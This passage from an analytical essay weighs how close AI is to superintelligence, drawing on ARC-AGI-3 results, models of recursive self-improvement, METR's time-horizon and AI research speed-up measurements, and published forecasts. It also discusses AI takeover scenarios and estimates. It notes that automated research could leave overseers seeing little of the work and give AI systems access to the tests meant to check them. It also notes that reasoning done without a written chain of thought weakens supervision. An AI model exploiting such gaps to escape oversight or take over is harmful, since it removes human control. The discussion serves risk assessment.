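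Amodei answers that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, though less well, and that many larger tasks consist of parts that someone can check. On this view, most of a programmer's work can be checked even if the success of the whole company can't. He admits that this is one of his main uncertainties. His answer is convincing for ordinary office work, but less so for choosing what to work on, where a mistake may take years to show and the task may not divide into parts.

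### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to expose the difference between knowing a lot and being able to learn something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each control does, what the goal is, and how to reach it, which people can do in every game.

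| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | best at launch | under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

On the day of the last result, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also gave Astra a score of 99.9 per cent. The two scores come from different set-ups, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. In the other set-up, which uses features designed by OpenAI, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared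 with $26,000.

OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard set-up held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison is unfair, because Sol's score came from the Standard set-up and Astra's did not. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard score.

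The lower number is the right one for comparing companies. For premise 2, the higher number is at least as relevant, because present methods include the software around a model. The human players didn't have to forget everything except their notes, either. But the gap shows how much Astra depends on having its memory managed for it, and ARC Prize believes that a true AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up.

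The number of moves is the result that bears most directly on learning from few examples. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. But the baseline describes ordinary players, and superintelligence would mean greatly outperforming the best ones.

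A sceptic could object that developers can train models on thousands of similar games, which would make the hidden games less new than they look. Scores alone can't show whether the sceptic is right. But the objection is harder to make each time models do well on a new test. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to test abilities that earlier training had not covered, and the best Standard score rose from almost nothing to more than 60 per cent in under six months.

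ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in ability but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody can define winning in advance.

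## Whether AI that does AI research could cover the distance

An AI system might be too weak to take over, and far short of superintelligence, but still good enough at AI research to build a superintelligence. Premise 1 would then be true, but the danger could still be near. This possibility also weakens the argument at premise 2, because that premise covers only present methods. If LeCun and Sutton are right that superintelligence needs a new method, people might take decades to find it, but many AI systems doing research might find it much sooner.

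AI systems that do AI research would not have to match people at everything. A system could be useless at law, diplomacy and plumbing and still design a better way to train a neural network. AI may therefore not need to reach human level, let alone superintelligence, before it can do this research.

### Good's feedback loop

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

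Good's argument began with a machine that was already superintelligent, so it did not explain how people would build the first one. Later writers started with less capable systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of a "seed AI" as a system whose changes to itself increase its capacity to make further improvements. A model that only learns to write better poems does not fit this description, because that skill does not help it improve itself further.

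Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the loop could include people, many agents, automatic tests and many computers, rather than just one program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains from one round help produce the next. An AI company already works somewhat like this. They add that even if AI does a growing share of research, that does not prove such a process is under way.

### When progress speeds itself up

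Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's "unquestionably". They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be the research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β).

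The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is often below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more copies, or abler ones, so R rises with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, which gives

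growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Here are two cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling of A takes a year:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | up about 15% | down about 19% |
| Time for the second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | about 6 years | about 30 years |

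At a constant pace, ten doublings would take ten years. With λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into less than eight years, and A would become infinite, which is impossible for any real technology.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. He points out that the time needed to complete the loop once would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example, the twenty-first doubling would take about three weeks and the forty-first about a day and a half. If an improved model takes a month to build and train, the doublings can't keep shortening like that. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity, which might still be much too fast for governments to keep up with.

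Even when λ is smaller than β, AI systems that do research could cause a large burst of progress. Suppose they suddenly multiply research effort by ten. With λ = 0.7, the pace of progress immediately rises fivefold and then declines. By the time it returns to its old level, the software is about 200 times as good as at the start. This takes just under four years, compared with nearly eight at the old pace. Nobody knows whether a 200-fold improvement would be enough for superintelligence, so whether λ exceeds β is a poor test of whether the process is dangerous.

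### What the estimates say

Whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio λ/β. Acceleration doesn't require the odd-looking assumption that doubling the effort more than doubles the pace (λ = 1.2), because λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 gives the same ratio. If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, dividing the growth rate of the software by that of the effort gives an estimate of the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

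This estimate is very uncertain. Other published estimates of yearly software progress run from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 for everything that goes into a model. If effort triples each year, the ratio could be from 0.4 to 2.1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Both ranges allow for either a rapid explosion or a process that soon fizzles out.

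The most serious objection to the model is that research also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and much of the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

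To see how much this matters, suppose that researchers account for a third of research effort and chips for two-thirds, so that

R = (researchers)^(1/3) × (chips)^(2/3).

Ten times as many researchers would then raise R only about 2.2 times, and progress would accelerate only if λ/β were greater than 3. Few of the estimates are that high. However, better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If it did so in full proportion, the same chips could run more experiments, and the threshold would return to 1.

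Nobody has settled how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 and got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. Other researchers have found that many past improvements in software helped large models much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, companies would need more chips to benefit from new algorithms, even if AI discovered them cheaply.

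The loop can also stall if AI speeds up only part of the work, because the rest then limits the overall speed (Amdahl's law). Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets half of the possible work out of its chips can at most double its speed on them.

### How much of the research AI does now

Nearly all the evidence on this comes from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share could also rise while people do as much research as before, because if Claude makes small experiments much easier to run, the company may run many more of them.

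On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be very useful, but it could not run a research programme alone.

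Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's researchers have probably become more than twice as productive overall, since they could hardly merge so much code if the rest of their work still took as long. Others at METR disagree. One reply to him is that when code is quicker to write, a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. This fits what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found elsewhere in the software industry, where coding activity rose far more than releases.

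Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview some code that trains a small language model and asked for a faster version. The result ran 52 times as fast. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The task suits AI unusually well because a computer can time each attempt within minutes. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have spent years improving the code that trains the largest models, so a similar gain there is very unlikely.

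Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran one of the few independent tests, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

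Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result supports O'Neill's view that AI carries out research better than it decides what is worth doing. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this gap is closing. When the company compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, the models it released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

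Surveys of how much AI helps are the weakest evidence. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers and found that they took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

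### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combined some of these figures to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In past data, each doubling of software efficiency added about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of that size would have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

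They then compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff had said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, the gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point, which is well short of 15. The true number is probably lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high and because staff are only one of the things research needs. On the other hand, this is an average over more than a year, and they believe that each point now adds more than it used to.

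Newer figures show that the answer could change quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is five points ahead, that doubling works out to about 15 per cent per point, which is at the threshold. But the figures come from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

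In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam went further the same month, arguing in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on the company's real research tasks. If AI were transforming AI research, we would expect its performance on such tasks to be rising. But a company could still gain a great deal from tools that had stopped improving on one set of tasks, so Naam's point is stronger evidence against an explosion already in progress than against a speed-up.

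The best evidence on the question has since come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, where they saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

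The central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Much of the difference from earlier assessments comes from the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have thought the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

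METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, without much certainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, and it thinks other causes contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had invented.

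METR's result warrants caution because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes both points. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this finding.

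Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a "road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This reason is sensible but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. METR was evidently free to criticise Anthropic, since it said that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

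A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the model with λ = 0.7, AI tools that multiplied research effort by 2.7 would double the pace, but progress would then slow unless effort increased for some other reason. One year of data from one company can't show whether the pace will keep rising without faster growth in staff and chips. But METR's result makes it hard to argue that AI has had little effect on AI research, and it is newer and based on better information than both Anthropic's September finding and Naam's article.

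### The September 2026 warning

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a joint paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The joint paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This is a much weaker condition than the infinite growth in the mathematical model, and a long enough burst of rapid progress would meet it even if progress later slowed.

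Their main argument is that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hardest to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also accept that either of these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, might slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

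This is compatible with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the loop's strength while people still do most of the research. The joint paper is mainly about what could happen once AI does nearly all of it. An engineer who uses AI still has to sleep, attend meetings and read the results, and these limits would disappear if AI did the whole job. The change might therefore be sudden, and earlier measurements could give little warning of it.

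The paper is most useful on how automated research would affect human oversight. People might see almost none of the work, and a small lead over rivals could become a decisive one. This also matters for premise 1, because AI systems that ran a company's research would have access to its computers, its unreleased models and the tests meant to check them. Christiano's takeover scenario begins from a position close to this. With that access, the systems might be able to do serious harm before anyone had built a superintelligence.

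Several of the authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, though they signed as individuals. They ask governments to place auditors inside these companies and to consider limiting the speed of progress, which makes it less likely that they are exaggerating what their products can do in order to advertise them.

### From mathematics to machine learning

Christiano's recent concern comes partly from AI's progress in mathematics. In a November lecture, he said that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October 2026 than people had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. According to BetaKit, he thinks it could because machine learning resembles mathematics in many respects, and AI companies put far more money and effort into automating machine learning than into automating mathematics.

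The mathematical results are impressive, but nobody has finished checking them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The company says the others could contain errors.

Christiano himself says that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. A correct proof needs no further test, but a training method that works well on a small model may fail on a large one, and a full-scale test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, AI that suggests a thousand new ideas a day will not by itself speed up those experiments.

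AI might, however, choose the ten experiments better. If one large experiment in 20 now leads to a useful improvement, and AI raised that to one in four, the company would make five times as many improvements with the same chips. Skill in mathematics might help, because theory can rule out some methods before anyone tests them. The two rejected papers don't settle whether AI can learn to judge which experiments are worth running.

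Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster and fitting a model into less memory, are already very like mathematics because a computer can easily check each attempt. Rapid progress in these areas is quite likely, and it would help the rest of AI research by reducing the computing resources every experiment needs. A new way of learning, of the kind LeCun and Sutton want, is harder to score. It may do worse than existing methods at first, as neural networks did for decades, and an AI trained to seek quick gains could abandon it too soon.

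## What measurements and forecasts say about the distance

Nobody can measure how far present AI is from superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever existed and nobody knows where one would fall on any scale. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving at particular kinds of work, but forecasters then have to guess how much more improvement is needed. Their answers range from next year to the next century.

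### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in 4 and 9 hours counts as a 6-hour task. METR excludes people who give up, answer wrongly or reach the eight-hour limit, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

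AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not the time the agent spends working. An agent may finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes.

The method solves a real problem. Models soon get nearly full marks on an ordinary test, and researchers can't compare scores on the old test with scores on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how human working time puts very different tests on one scale, from one-second steps to research problems that occupy an expert for a day. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-4 had one of about four minutes. Metavert's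 *METR Benchmarking* gives these recent values from METR's data, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets where they are available:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

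The 50 per cent horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80 per cent horizon grew by only four minutes. An employer deciding which tasks to give a model without checking its work would have noticed little difference.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher's warning: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a test had only six tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completed three, the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,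 METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows little more than that its time horizon is at least 16 hours.

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as evidence about public models' ability to do AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.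 Designing a good test is close to the kind of research judgement that O'Neill thinks AI lacks, so this failure is better evidence about the distance than another coding score would be.

### From 16 hours to a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours. Getting there takes log₂(125), or almost exactly seven, doublings. How long seven doublings take depends on which past trend continues:

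- At 89 days each, the rate since 2024 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), they take 1.7 years.
- At four months each, the rate in several later estimates, they take 2.3 years.
- At seven months each, METR's original long-run rate, they take about 4 years.

A model would reach a one-year horizon in late 2027, mid-2028 or spring 2030, counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

The rate could also change. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the seven doublings would take about 1.7 years instead of 2.3. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a large part of companies' spending on computation and so be harder to scale up. A company that spends 1 per cent of its computation budget on reinforcement learning can do ten times as much by increasing the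 budget by 9 per cent, but one that already spends half would need five and a half times its budget. METR's November results still show exponential growth on some tasks, but that doesn't settle whether the rate has fallen.

Even a model with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be a superintelligence. By definition, a skilled person can do every task on METR's list, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. The tasks come mainly from software and related research, a small part of what a superintelligence would have to do well. The horizon also can't measure abilities that people lack altogether, because a task that no person can complete has no human working time.

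A model with a one-year horizon would still matter a great deal, because thousands of copies could attempt year-long research projects at once, and half of the projects might succeed. These copies might be able to design a superintelligence even if they weren't superintelligent themselves.

### Work inside the companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite way to succeed. Lee points out that real work usually depends on other people and other jobs, that its goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

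Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the companies' own work. At 80 per cent success, he finds real-world horizons more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the chart's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Kokotajlo and others published that scenario in 2025. In one version, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and later kills almost everyone.

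If Naam is right only about the present level, the delay is just 20 months or so, because a factor of 30 is about five doublings at four months each. His claim about growth matters much more, because a horizon that barely grows might never reach a year. But four months is a short period over which to measure growth, and one company's tasks may have become harder as its staff gave agents more ambitious work. Naam leaves Anthropic largely out of the comparison because it has published less detailed data, even though METR found the speed-up there.

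### An index and a finished test

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale with arbitrary units. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, based on which models do well on which tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Astra 167.

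From GPT-5 to Astra, the best public score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. This looks like steady progress, unlike the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. The findings differ partly because METR counted three unreleased models. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals.

Ord offers a third explanation, that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), calls this the strongest pushback she has seen. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. The economist Karthik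 Tadepalli checked part of the argument against public data, expecting to undermine it, but was convinced.

In the interview with Christiano, Patel asks why revenue growth is slowing if the pace of progress has doubled. The speed-up depends largely on unreleased models, which customers can't buy, so sales would be slow to reflect it. Slower sales growth would be stronger evidence against METR's finding if it continued after those models were released.

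Anthropic had promised to strengthen security and monitoring before its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it reported that it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR got a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and that Anthropic has since said in a share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold. But the threshold concerns the speed of research, which a company can double while still far from superintelligence.

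FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a hard test can stop being useful. Epoch AI commissioned 50 research-level mathematics problems for it, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the test began in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

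In 14 months, models went from solving almost none of these problems to solving all of them, and guessing can't explain that. But a full score doesn't show whether a model can barely solve the problems or could solve much harder ones. Every problem also had an answer that a computer could check. Tests can miss progress as well as exaggerate it. Rodriguez adds that METR has noticed that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

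### Dated forecasts

Forecasters often use the same words for different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about two easier sets of tests. For "weakly general" AI, one system has to pass a conversation test, do well in two exams and learn an old video game. The harder of the two sets includes a two-hour conversation test and assembling a complicated model car. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about machines doing every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

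The newest forecasts from people who follow the companies closely date from November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He disagrees on this with the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, whose own figure must therefore be at least 50 per cent.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
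| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI much better than people at almost everything | about 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Shlegeris, reported by Rodriguez | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| AI Futures Project, reported by thezvi | AI that can do all AI research | at least 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | general AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
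| AI Impacts (2023) | every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, on the panel's definition | median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Comparing two of these forecasts with the others takes some arithmetic. A constant one-in-three chance each year would make the event more likely than not after about 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40 per cent.

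The wording of a question alone can change the forecast date by decades. The two AI Impacts questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, have answers 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and the answers should be nearly the same. On Metaculus, the harder tests add about four years, probably in part because the model car test requires a capable robot.

Disagreement about trends better explains the differences among Christiano, Mowshowitz and Naam. They have seen much the same public evidence from 2026 but disagree about whether faster progress on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. Survey timing also matters. The institute questioned its experts before the summer's incidents, GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment, and has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

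*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that most people in this small community expect extreme risks, such as the overthrow of a government, in a few years rather than a few months. It describes the view that an overthrow could come as early as May as an outlier. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year but called for far more and better evidence.

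### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, sometimes by expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but many hospitals are still short of radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within six months, but 14 months later his company put the figure at a little over 80 per cent.

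Recent forecasts of AI test results have usually underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar forecasting error by its own team. "No-CoT" means the model may not write out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team had predicted that models would pass a seven-minute horizon under this restriction by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. A longer no-CoT horizon also makes it harder to supervise AI by reading its reasoning, because the model can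 do more without writing anything down.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as thezvi recalls. After METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong and shifted his forecast towards superintelligence arriving within one to two years.

The doubling that METR found at Anthropic came a few months earlier than in *AI 2027*, which puts its version in early 2027. On real work, however, Naam finds AI far behind the scenario. Kokotajlo's own expectations have moved back and forth. In late 2025 he said "around 2030", and a year later he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

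In this small sample, AI tended to pass well-defined tests sooner than people expected, but to take over the work those tests are supposed to represent later than they expected. Nobody can say whether reaching superintelligence will be more like passing a test or taking over the work. The survey forecasts are probably too late if AI research turns out to consist mainly of checkable problems, and the one-year forecasts are probably too early if it depends on judgement and slow experiments.

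### Estimates of takeover and extinction

Published probabilities of disaster differ in the outcome, the period and the conditions they assume.

| Source | Outcome | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% | none |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | none |
| AI Impacts, median (2023) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | none |
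| Carlsmith (2022 revision) | existential catastrophe by 2070 | more than 10% | none |
| Hubinger | extinction within ten years | more than 10% | none |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% | none |
| Christiano, in his lectures | takeover | about 50% | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Shlegeris, reported by Rodriguez | takeover | more than 50% | someone builds superintelligence within a year |
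| MIRI's research leadership | extinction | more than 90% | governments don't step in soon |

Shlegeris's estimate is conditional on someone building sufficiently capable AI, while the unconditional estimates already include the chance that nobody does. Multiplying his two figures gives at least a one-in-six risk of takeover within the next year or so.

Christiano thinks that if companies went ahead at full speed, there would be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence over the next year and the risk would be well above 10 per cent. If nearly all of that risk comes through superintelligence, his figures imply that a superintelligence built this way would have more than a 30 per cent chance of taking over. He stresses that nobody can derive such a number from a model or past cases, and that anybody's figure is a subjective opinion.

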